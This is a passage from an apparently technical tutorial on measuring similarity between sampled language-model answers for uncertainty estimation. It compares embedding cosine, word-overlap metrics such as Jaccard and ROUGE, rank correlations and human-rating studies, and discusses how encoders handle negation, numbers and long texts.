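Encoding each text separately saves a lot of time. An NLI classifier processes both texts of a pair together, so comparing 20 samples in both directions takes 380 runs. A sentence encoder needs only 20 runs, and computing the 190 cosines then takes almost no time. For 10,000 sentences, Reimers and Gurevych report 65 hours for processing pairs together and 5 seconds for encoding sentences separately. But the encoder compresses each text without access to the other, so it cannot compare them word by word.

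### The formula

For two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … ) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator of the cosine is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses three invented vectors, u = (2, 1, 2), v = (1, 2, 2) and w = (2, −2, 1). The squares of each vector's components sum to 9, so each has length 3. The dot product of u and v is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9 ≈ 0.89. The dot product of u and w is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so their cosine is 4/9 ≈ 0.44. The dot product of v and w is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so their cosine is 0 and they are at right angles.

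The cosine between two sentence embeddings depends only on their directions, so multiplying one embedding by ten doesn't change the score. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

### Paraphrases with few words in common

Cosine recognizes shared content much better than word overlap does when two texts express it in different words. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model paraphrase eight collections of documents, from forum posts to scientific abstracts, and checked samples by hand to confirm that the rewrites kept the meaning. Across the collections and temperature settings, the average Jaccard similarity between originals and rewrites ranged from 0.30 to 0.59, while the average cosine, using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder, ranged from 0.93 to 0.98. The average cosine was between 0.68 and 0.74 when originals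 were paired with randomly chosen rewrites.

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 made the model change more words, but the cosine barely changed. On the scientific abstracts, Jaccard fell from 0.53 to 0.46 while cosine fell from 0.984 to 0.979. Cosine was still not independent of wording. The forum answers had both the lowest Jaccard and the lowest cosine, perhaps because the model also changed their meaning more.

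This test was easy because the random pairs were mostly about different subjects. Samples for the same prompt share a subject, so it is harder to tell apart those that make different claims about it.

Some encoders can also compare texts in different languages, which share almost no words. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, used one of these, SONAR, to compare books with a library of English texts. Some of the books were translations of works in the library, and others were new to it. For each book, they averaged the cosine between its passages and the closest passages in the library. Most of the translations scored higher than the new books, but the groups overlapped. A French translation of *Pride and Prejudice*, whose English original was in the library, scored 0.44, while *The Burning of Chelsea*, a new book, scored 0.51.

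### Negation

An encoder that gives little weight to small changes in wording can miss the ones that reverse the meaning. Kersting and colleagues show this using SONAR and a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars, in which funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while "may not be available" gives 0.98, so the contradictory sentence scores higher than the one that agrees.

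The Jaccard similarities for the same two pairs are 0.95 and 0.98, almost identical to the cosines. "Very well" adds two words and "not" adds one, so in this example the encoder did no better than counting the added words.

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) ran a similar comparison on nine newer encoders. The reference sentence was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People had rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to it, at 0.96 out of 1. The table gives the cosines for five of the encoders.

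| Encoder | Reference and paraphrase | Reference and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine encoders scored the negation higher, and the ninth gave a tie.

Cao then used software to negate sentences from a standard dataset of pairs with human ratings. When people had rated two sentences as very dissimilar, the encoders scored the first sentence closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99% of cases. That ranking is reasonable, because the rating scale gives 0 to pairs on different topics, and a sentence has more in common with its negation than with a sentence about something else. The pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent are a better guide to samples for the same prompt. On those, the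 encoders scored the paraphrase above the negation only 77% of the time.

The same thing happens with instructions. In Frias (2026), *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" has a cosine of 0.96 with a version that begins "Administer the study drug". Cosines ranged from 0.83 to almost 1 for 56 edits that broke the meaning of a text, and from 0.87 to 0.99 for 15 faithful rewrites.

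Frias traces this to the way people write. Reversing a statement usually takes one or two words, while restating it replaces most of them. In a separate set of test pairs, the natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and the full restatements about 0.06. An encoder with any sensitivity to wording will therefore tend to score the reversals higher. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons. Their vectors contain information about negation, but differences in wording can outweigh it. Each of these comparisons used only ten pairs of each kind, so the percentages are rough.

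Newer tests suggest that negation may no longer be the hardest change to detect. *Sentence Smith* and *ALEE* both measure how often encoders fail when a small edit changes a sentence's meaning. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), negation accounted for 29% of the failures, swapping who did what to whom for 21%, and replacing a word with a more general one for about 9%. In *ALEE* (2026), which covers many languages, negation was consistently the easiest of the four edit types to detect, though every encoder still failed on some pairs. The tests use different sentences and encoders, so they don't prove that encoders have improved.

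### Numbers and names

Sentence encoders are also poor at comparing numbers, which is a problem for questions about dates and amounts. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 encoders on a search task that depended on the numbers in the text. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. They did best on decimals, with an accuracy of 0.62, and worst on four-digit whole numbers, where they did no better than guessing. Years are four-digit whole numbers, so the encoders would probably struggle to tell 1932 from 1923.

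*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found a likely reason. For 19 of 24 encoders, the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more closely than their value. For example, 1932 differs from 1832 in one digit and from 1929 in two, although 1929 is only three years away. A year that is wrong by a century may therefore get a high score because it looks like the right one.

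Kersting and colleagues show more directly what happens to numbers, although they were testing something else. They used SONAR, which has a decoder that turns vectors back into text. Ten times, they added a little random noise to the vector of a sentence about government costs and decoded the result. The sentence put the cost at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 million to $87 million. All ten decoded versions kept the $29 million and most of the wording, but none kept the range, which became "$77–$87 million" in some and "$7,700 to $8,700" in another. The decoder may have caused some of these errors, but they suggest that the vector encoded the range imprecisely.

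In Frias's two test sets, changed quantities or units were even harder to catch than negation. The AUROC for separating them from faithful rewrites was 0.16 in one set and 0.07 in the other. Both are far below 0.5, so a text with a changed quantity or unit usually scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

Names pose the same difficulty, because swapping one for another leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Developers have started to include such swaps in training data.

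### A scale without a natural zero

A Jaccard similarity of 0 means that two texts have no words in common, but the cosine for unrelated texts depends on the encoder. Unrelated documents in the study by Huang and colleagues had an average cosine of about 0.7, and could average 0.2 or 0.9 with another encoder. When Cao scored pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity, most encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but those in the E5 series gave 0.6 to 1.

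One cause is the formula that contrastive training usually minimizes. If the anchor has a cosine of s⁺ with the positive example and s₁, s₂ and so on with the negative ones, the formula is

loss = −log( e^s⁺ / (e^s⁺ + e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …) )

Adding 0.5 to every cosine multiplies every term by e^0.5, which cancels out. An encoder that gives paraphrases a cosine of 0.9 and unrelated texts 0.7 therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 0.4 and 0.2. Training favors a larger gap between the two groups, regardless of their absolute cosines.

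Another cause is anisotropy: many encoders produce vectors that share a large common component and so point in roughly the same direction. Adding 10 to every number in the invented vectors u and w gives (12, 11, 12) and (12, 8, 11). The differences between them are unchanged, but their cosine rises from 0.44 to 0.99. How much this matters depends on the encoder, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple check for whether cosine is reliable for a particular encoder.

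A cosine of 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts score on the same encoder. With that baseline, a reader can rescale the score. If unrelated texts average 0.70, a score of 0.85 lies halfway between unrelated and identical texts. But 0.70 is too low a baseline for outputs sampled from the same prompt, because even contradictory ones share a topic and many words. A better baseline would be the average cosine between pairs of outputs that a person has marked as disagreeing. Rescaling would not turn the score into a probability of being correct, since that also depends on how often the model is right.

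### Does 99.5% similarity mean that a model understood?

In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four language models answer 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. They used a Llama model to summarize the replies people had posted, and these summaries served as reference answers. The answers from Mistral-7B had an average cosine of 99.5% with the references, but an average BLEU-1 score of only 6%. BLEU-1 measures the share of an answer's words that also occur in the reference, usually with a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. Krishnappa and colleagues concluded that the models had preserved the meaning while using almost entirely different words.

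Their own data give several reasons to doubt this. All four models had cosine scores between 99.1% and 99.5%, which hardly distinguished them, although their ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 9% to 20%. An NLI classifier found that only 3% to 9% of the answers entailed the reference and labelled 86% to 90% neutral.

In one example, the question was about the strangest unsolved mystery. The reference answer included the pyramids, the Dyatlov Pass deaths, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, while Gemma2-9B answered with the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The cosine was 99.52%, slightly above Mistral's average, although Earhart was not in the reference. Krishnappa and colleagues count this as a success because the answer names a valid mystery. The answer is reasonable, but it does not mean the same thing as the reference.

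Another question was which words people say most often at work. GPT-OSS-20B answered with a list that began "Hello, thanks, please". The reference described the replies, mentioning jargon and humorous comments. The two had a BLEU-1 score of 0 and a cosine of 97.95%. Since a list of words and a description of a discussion can score 98%, a score of 99.5% is weak evidence of shared meaning.

The likely explanation is the encoder. Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the token vectors of RoBERTa-large, a model similar to BERT, apparently without first training it on sentence pairs. This method worked poorly for Reimers and Gurevych, and a large common component in the vectors would push all the scores towards 100%. Scoring each answer against the reference for a different question would test this. If those pairs also scored about 99%, the figure would be almost no evidence of comprehension.

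The order of the scores may still be useful, even though they fall in a narrow range and their size is misleading. For example, 59% of Mistral's answers scored above 99.5%, compared with 11% of Gemma's, and Mistral also had higher ROUGE scores.

### Long texts

Changing one word affects the vector of a long text less than that of a short one. With mean pooling, each token contributes 10% of the average in a text of ten tokens and 0.5% in a text of 200. The real effect is less regular, because each token also influences the vectors of the others, but it still shrinks with length, as it does for Jaccard overlap.

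Kersting and colleagues found signs of this when they tested ways of detecting altered sentences in US regulations. One method encoded two neighbouring sentences together and looked for the closest pair in the original text. Another encoded the sentences separately and compared the difference between their vectors with differences in the original. Both used cosine and excluded the least clear half of the cases. The first method missed 25% of the altered pairs and the second 7%. Kersting and colleagues attribute the first method's misses to cosine's trouble with negation inside a longer text, although the methods also differed in other ways.

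Encoders also have a maximum input length, typically 512 tokens for those based on BERT, and the software may drop any text beyond it without a warning. Two long answers that differ only in their conclusions could then receive identical vectors. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence avoids this problem and gives each changed word more weight, but it requires a rule for matching sentences between the two answers.

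### Does cosine reflect similarity at all?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. They studied recommendation systems that represent each user and each item, such as a film, as a vector. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of a user and an item predicts whether the user will choose it. Training doesn't use the cosine between two items, but people often use it afterwards to find similar items.

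Different vectors can produce the same predictions but have different cosines. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (3, 2). The dot products are 5 and 1, so the system recommends the first film. If we multiply the first number in each film's vector by 10 and divide the user's first number by 10, the films become (10, 1) and (10, −1) and the user becomes (0.3, 2). The dot products are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films rises from 0 to 0.98.

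Steck and colleagues prove that one common way of training linear models leaves the scaling of the embedding dimensions open. For some models, a permissible rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Another way of training gives unique cosines, though they note that these may not be the best measure of similarity. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but their proofs cover only linear models. They suggest training on cosine itself as one remedy.

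Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine. If all vectors must have length 1 and the training objective suits that constraint, the ambiguity disappears. Cosine then gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance, because 1 minus the cosine is half the squared distance between the vectors.

Many sentence encoders meet this condition, since contrastive training often uses cosine in its loss. Stretching one position of the vectors would change the cosines and therefore the loss, so training constrains the scale of each position. Training constrained the original Sentence-BERT less, because its classifier did not calculate cosines and could compensate for a stretched position by giving it less weight. Its cosines still agreed fairly well with human ratings, and Reimers and Gurevych got roughly the same results with two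 other distance measures.

Steck and colleagues' objection is therefore a good reason to check how an encoder was trained, but a weaker reason to reject cosine for sentences. The errors with negation and numbers would remain even if the cosines were unique, because they come from the notion of similarity the encoder learned from its training pairs.

### Encoders trained to notice negation

If training defines similarity, different training pairs should reduce these errors. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) tested this on the MPNet encoder in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 31,000 sentences, each with four kinds of negation and two kinds of hedging, such as adding "probably". They used contrastive training to move each sentence's embedding closer to those of its hedged versions and away from those of its negated ones.

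With the new encoder, HedgeMPNet, the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. For "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which agree despite the word "no", it rose from 0.78 to 0.85. HedgeMPNet had therefore learned to do more than penalize negative words. The table compares the two encoders on broader tests, where higher scores are better.

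| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR, search queries that depend on negation | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Classifying texts | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Matching human similarity ratings | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| General search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Grouping texts into clusters | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Guessing would score 25 on NevIR, so MPNet did much worse than chance and HedgeMPNet somewhat better than chance. The average loss on general tasks was small, but the drops in search and clustering were large. Truong and colleagues also found that more training data improved the negation results but weakened general ability, with the best balance at around 150,000 examples.

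Those drops may matter less for comparing samples, because search and clustering mostly involve telling topics apart and the samples already share one. The training on hedges could cause a different problem, because it teaches the encoder to treat "It probably opened in 1932" as close to "It opened in 1932". That suits comparing the answers themselves, but it hides the doubt in the first sentence.

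Cao's method leaves the encoder unchanged. A cosine is a sum with one term for each position in the vectors, and some positions contribute more when a sentence is paired with its paraphrase than with its negation. Cao calculated the average difference for each position and gave more weight to the positions where it was large. The paraphrase then scored higher than the negation in 82% of cases, up from 77%, while the correlation with human ratings fell by about one point out of 100. On a harder test, which combined negation with antonyms, 200 training examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74%. Users can apply the weights when negation matters and use the original vectors otherwise.

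Neither method deals with wrong numbers or names. *Focus On Facts* (2026) trains an encoder on a wider range of errors, using 83,689 passages from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific abstracts. For each passage, a language model wrote a faithful version in a different style, up to five times as long, and a near-copy with one factual or logical change, such as a different name, number or order of events. The encoder cannot succeed by comparing the wording, because the near-copy looks more like the original than the faithful version does. Bridge answers B and C contain errors of this kind, but the training passages were roughly 50 to 500 words long, so the benefit might not carry over to six-word answers.

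## Do the metrics rank pairs of texts in the same order?

Each kind of metric has its own scale, so a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.85 could describe the same pair of texts. For many purposes, including computing AUROC, only the order of the scores matters. Two metrics with very different scores can be interchangeable for these purposes if they rank pairs in the same order.

### Spearman rank correlation

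Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. To calculate it, replace each score with its rank, so that the highest score gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. Tied scores share the average of the ranks they cover. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same result:

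ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

The table ranks the bridge answers by their similarity to A, "The bridge was opened in 1932".

| | Answer | Mark | Jaccard | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | In 1932 the bridge was opened | right | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| C | The bridge was not opened in 1932 | wrong | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
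| B | The bridge was opened in 1923 | wrong | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| D | It first carried traffic in 1932 | right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1932 | right | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Jaccard and ROUGE-1 rank the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation ρ is 1. Between Jaccard and ROUGE-L, the rank of F differs by 2 and the ranks of B and C by 1 each. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The correlation between Jaccard and ROUGE-2 is 0.82, which needs the full calculation because of the tie.

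The rankings differ because the metrics count different things. F has exactly A's words in a different order, so it ranks first on Jaccard and ROUGE-1, which ignore word order. ROUGE-L penalizes the reordering, which puts F below two wrong answers, B and C.

ROUGE-2 gives F and B the same score because each keeps four of A's five word pairs. F loses "opened in", which doesn't matter, while B loses "in 1932", which contains the answer. C also keeps four, but the added "not" makes it longer, so it scores slightly lower.

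All four metrics put the wrong answers B and C above the correct answers D and E. A ranking by meaning would tie F, D and E at the top and B and C at the bottom. The correlation with that ranking is −0.29 for Jaccard, −0.44 for ROUGE-2 and −0.87 for ROUGE-L. The metrics agree fairly well with one another even though they all correlate negatively with the ranking by meaning, so their agreement is not evidence that any of them is right. These five answers were chosen to expose the problem, and a typical set of samples would be less extreme.

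### When the metrics must agree

If no text repeats a word, Jaccard overlap and ROUGE-1 F1 rank any collection of pairs in the same order, because ROUGE-1 F1 then equals 2J/(1 + J), which increases with the Jaccard overlap J. ROUGE-L F1 also gives this ranking if the shared words appear in the same order in both texts of every pair.

One-word answers meet both conditions. The overlap metrics then only check whether two answers are identical. Cosine also gives identical answers the top score, but it doesn't give all other pairs the same score. An encoder would probably put "1932" closer to "1923" than to "Paris", while the overlap metrics give both pairs 0.

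Jaccard and ROUGE-1 can rank pairs differently when a text repeats words. Against the reference "New York", the answer "New York, New York" scores higher than "New York City" on Jaccard (1 against 0.67) but lower on ROUGE-1 (0.67 against 0.80).

Two metrics that rank pairs of texts identically can still rank questions differently when their scores are averaged over pairs, even if no text repeats a word. Suppose three samples for one question are "1932", "1932" and "1923", and three samples for another are "in 1932", "in 1923" and "in 1930". The average Jaccard similarity is 0.33 for both questions. The average ROUGE-1 score is 0.33 for the first question and 0.50 for the second, although two of the three samples agree in the first and none do in the second.

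### When they diverge

Paraphrasing lowers word overlap much more than cosine, so overlap scores may barely separate paraphrases from texts with different meanings. *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models* (2025) tested metrics on short descriptions of software features. Twenty pairs had the same meaning but about half their words changed, and twenty had different meanings. BLEU, which can also count short runs of shared words, averaged 65 out of 100 on the paraphrases and 56 on the pairs with different meanings. ROUGE averaged 55 and 50. With gaps this small, many individual paraphrases could score lower than pairs with different meanings.

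*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports Jaccard similarities from 0.44 to 0.97 between repeated outputs, and cautions that Jaccard counts every rewording as drift. This makes a model look less stable than it is.

A difference in length limits Jaccard and ROUGE scores but not cosine scores. Jaccard and ROUGE will rank a bare "1932" paired with a long explanation that gives the same year below two explanations that give different years but share most of their words. Embedding cosine could reverse that order, but this is uncertain because sentence encoders handle numbers poorly.

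The overlap metrics differ more on long texts. Suppose two answers contain the same two 100-word paragraphs in opposite orders. ROUGE-1 is 1, and ROUGE-2 is above 0.99 because the swap breaks only the word pair where the paragraphs meet. ROUGE-L falls to around 0.5 because the longest common subsequence covers little more than one paragraph. Long answers also repeat words more, which increases the difference between Jaccard and ROUGE-1.

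The choice of metric can change a study's conclusion. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 metrics to measure how alike different models' answers to open-ended prompts are. On a normalized scale, embedding similarity gave the highest score, 0.91, compared with 0.51 for ROUGE-L and 0.34 for BLEU. Someone who used only embeddings would conclude that the models are nearly interchangeable, but the ROUGE-L and BLEU scores show that the models word their answers quite differently.

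### How well do the metrics match people's ratings?

When metrics disagree, one way to choose between them is to ask people. Wu, Lin and colleagues did this for repeated answers from the same model (*Estimating LLM Consistency*, 2025). They took 50 prompts from CoQA, which contains questions about short stories, and 50 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains real conversations with chatbots. They removed prompts that were inappropriate, time-sensitive or likely to produce very long replies, as well as coding questions, because most raters could not judge the answers.

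One of three small open models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B or Mistral-7B) answered each prompt ten times at its default temperature, which gave 45 pairs of samples per prompt and 4,500 in total. Only 2,938 of the pairs were unique, because the models often gave the same answer more than once.

The researchers recruited 2,976 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person rated five pairs, each from a different prompt, on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). The instructions asked them to compare the underlying meanings and gave an example for each rating. At least five people rated each pair. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest, so when a pair had five raters, only three ratings counted.

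They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these averages and four metrics: BLEU, ROUGE, Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) embedding similarity, and BERTScore. BERTScore falls between word overlap and embedding similarity. It matches each token in one text with the token in the other whose BERT vector is most similar, then averages these similarities. The study did not include Jaccard.

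| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | CoQA | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | LMSYS | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama | CoQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama | LMSYS | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | CoQA | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | LMSYS | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

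USE had the highest correlation overall, but the four metrics were within 0.04 of each other. The choice of model and prompts affected the correlation far more than the choice of metric did. USE was best for Llama and worst for Mistral, where BERTScore did best or tied for best.

Answer length may explain part of this. Mistral's answers averaged 49 tokens on CoQA, compared with 19 for the other two models, and 134 on LMSYS, compared with 37 for Gemma and 46 for Llama. USE compresses a whole answer into one vector, while BERTScore compares tokens individually. The study did not test this explanation.

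Repetition probably matters too. Only 52% of Gemma's pairs and 56% of Llama's were unique, compared with 89% of Mistral's. Many of the others were pairs of identical answers, which every metric gives its top score. The researchers did not show these pairs to the main raters, because 17 of 20 people in a small trial had given identical answers a 5. If the correlations include these pairs, as the total of 4,500 suggests, some of the high correlations for Gemma and Llama reflect how often the models repeated themselves, and Mistral's lower ones are a better guide to how the metrics handle answers that differ.

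All four metrics did worse on the LMSYS prompts, except that BLEU did slightly better for Mistral. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because researchers have developed these methods mostly on artificial test sets, but they did not investigate the cause. There are other likely reasons. Answers to a question about a story tend to reuse the story's words, so a difference in wording is more likely to reflect a difference in content. A chat prompt, such as how language models can help in daily life, has many good answers that share little wording or content. The chat answers were also two to three times as long, and people rated them about one point less similar on average.

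### Judging a whole response instead of a pair

Consistency-based estimates use averages rather than individual pairs, so the researchers compared those too. For each response, they averaged its similarity to the other nine samples, once with human ratings and once with each metric. They also averaged the ten results to get one score per prompt. Among the existing methods, USE again agreed best with the human ratings, with a correlation of about 0.8, ahead of BERTScore, BLEU, ROUGE and semantic entropy, which groups samples by meaning.

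They then tried to predict the human scores without comparing samples. For every token a model writes, its internal probabilities show how likely the alternatives were. They calculated the mean, minimum, maximum and sum of four measures based on these probabilities over each response, which gave 16 numbers. None of these alone matched USE, though the maximum token entropy scored 0.75. A weighted combination of all 16, fitted to the human ratings, scored 0.82, about the same as USE at 0.81.

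The combination avoids drawing extra samples, but it needs access to the model's internals and a set of human ratings to fit the weights. With only 100 prompts, the researchers could not determine how many ratings would be enough. They concluded that none of the automatic methods can fully replace human judgement. A correlation of 0.8 leaves room for serious errors, since Jaccard and ROUGE-L have a correlation of 0.7 on the bridge answers, yet only one of them ranks a correct answer above two wrong ones.

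### Is similarity the right thing to ask people about?

A metric that correlates highly with human ratings reflects how alike two texts seem to a reader. An uncertainty estimate meant to detect factual errors depends instead on whether two samples can both be true.

The rating scale in the user study illustrates the difference. Its example of a 2 pairs "They flew out of the nest in groups" with "They flew into the nest together", and its example of a 1 pairs a woman playing the violin with a young lady who enjoys listening to the guitar. The two sentences about the nest conflict if they describe the same event, while the two about music could both be true. The conflicting pair gets the higher rating because its sentences have more in common.

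*SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) provides evidence from a larger set, called SICK, of about 10,000 English sentence pairs. Ten people rated how related the sentences in each pair were, from 1 to 5, and marked whether one entailed or contradicted the other. Of the 712 contradictory pairs in the test half, 653 had an average rating of 3 or more, and none had an average below 2. In one pair, rated 3.6, boys were playing outdoors and a man was smiling in the first sentence, while no boy was playing and no man was smiling in the second.

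Word overlap had a moderate Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings of relatedness. But when Marelli and colleagues used it to classify pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, it matched the human labels 56.2% of the time, slightly less often than always answering "neutral" (56.7%).

SICK probably overstates the problem. Its creators made contradictions by editing sentences, often by adding a negation, so the contradictory pairs had a lot in common. A program that only looked for negative words could find 86.4% of them. People were also rating relatedness, which *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) distinguishes from equivalence of meaning. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) studied a corpus in which contradictory pairs had the lowest average similarity of any relation and pairs that entailed each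 other had the highest. How similar people rate contradictory pairs seems to depend on the instructions and on how the pairs were made.

People's similarity ratings can also mix meaning with presentation. In one example from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated their similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall. A bulleted list and a paragraph that make the same claims could get a lower rating just because they look different.

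A test built around conflicting sentences ranks the metrics very differently. *LexFlip* (2026) edited French legal sentences to reverse their legal meaning, then measured how far each metric's score fell as a share of the gap between its scores for identical and unrelated sentences. The fall was 2% to 4% for seven embedding and BERTScore variants, 8% for Jaccard, and 67% for an NLI classifier run in both directions.

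All seven of those variants still ranked the identical sentence above the reversed one every time. A rank correlation would give them a perfect score because it ignores the size of the gap. But a system that groups samples by a similarity cutoff would almost certainly put the law and its reversal in the same group. NLI ranked the pairs correctly less often, 93.3% of the time, and one classifier gave sentences an average entailment probability of only 0.78 when paired with themselves.

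Human similarity ratings are a sensible standard for measuring how different an answer would seem to a user who asked again. Wu and colleagues have this purpose in mind, since they treat consistency as separate from accuracy. For catching factual errors, it would be better to ask people whether two samples give the same answer, conflict, or differ in compatible ways. The third category matters on open questions, such as a request for an unsolved mystery, where two samples can name different mysteries without either being wrong.

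### Why published correlations are hard to compare

The original tests of BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore used different texts, human judgements and statistics, so their reported correlations with human judgement can't be compared directly. A metric with a correlation of 0.75 in one paper isn't necessarily better than a metric with 0.6 in another. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews these tests. BLEU's developers used Chinese-to-English translations, and Chin-Yew Lin used news summaries for ROUGE. Both compared average scores for whole systems. BERTScore's developers used translations, image captions and paraphrases, and tested individual texts as well as systems.

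Results conflict even within the ROUGE family. In their review, Oliva and colleagues describe a 2013 comparison by Rankel and colleagues in which ROUGE-4 was the strongest variant on news summaries and ROUGE-1 the weakest. Cohan and Goharian found in 2016 that ROUGE-3 was among the better variants for scientific articles. In 2017, Peyrard and colleagues found ROUGE-1 best on another dataset. Oliva and colleagues also note that correlations with human ratings change with the reference texts, the raters' expertise, and whether people judge fluency or accuracy.

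*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) shows how large these effects can be when one team runs the same software on several tasks. The table gives Spearman correlations with human scores for two ROUGE variants and one version of COMET, a metric trained on human ratings of translations.

| Task | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading-comprehension answers in English | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
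| Answers to questions in Czech | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| News summaries in English | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

COMET does better than ROUGE-1 on reading comprehension but worse on summaries. ROUGE-2 does much worse than ROUGE-1 on reading comprehension but almost as well on summaries. The figures for Ukrainian are near zero because the default ROUGE program discards most Cyrillic letters. Eigler and colleagues think the figures for translation into Czech are low because the competing systems were all good. When texts barely differ in quality, small errors in the human scores have a large effect on the figures.

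Even with the same texts and human ratings, the ranking of metrics depends on how their correlation with those ratings is calculated. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared 12 common methods, which combine four ways of grouping the scores with three correlation coefficients. A researcher can pool all the texts, calculate a correlation for each input and average the results, do the same for each system, or average each system's scores before calculating the correlation. No two methods ranked 32 metrics in the same order, and the choice of grouping changed the order more than the choice of coefficient.

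Pooling raised the correlations in the user study. The overall correlation was 0.75 for USE and 0.74 for BLEU, but the averages of their six separate correlations are 0.69 and 0.67. People rated the CoQA pairs as more similar than the LMSYS pairs, so a metric that distinguishes the two sets of prompts raises its overall correlation. That ability is useful for deciding which questions a model answers consistently, but not for choosing the best of ten samples for a single prompt. Judging a metric for that second use requires a correlation calculated separately within each prompt.

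## How do pairwise similarities become an uncertainty estimate?

Comparing 20 samples in pairs gives 190 similarity scores, which an uncertainty estimate reduces to one number. The scores form a similarity matrix, with one row and one column for each sample. The entry sᵢⱼ is the similarity between samples i and j, and the diagonal entries, which compare each sample with itself, are normally 1. An NLI classifier can score a pair differently depending on the order of the texts, so Lin and colleagues average the two scores to make the matrix symmetric.

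### Averaging

The simplest method is to take the mean. With m samples, the mean of one row gives a confidence score for one answer, and the mean of the whole matrix gives an uncertainty score for the question:

- confidence in answer i = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₘ) / m
- uncertainty about the question = 1 − (sum of all entries) / m²

Lin and colleagues call an answer's row total its degree, a term from graph theory. If each sample is a point and each similarity is the strength of the line between two points, the degree measures how strongly a sample is connected to the rest.

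Every answer to a question gets the same uncertainty score, so only the confidence score can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

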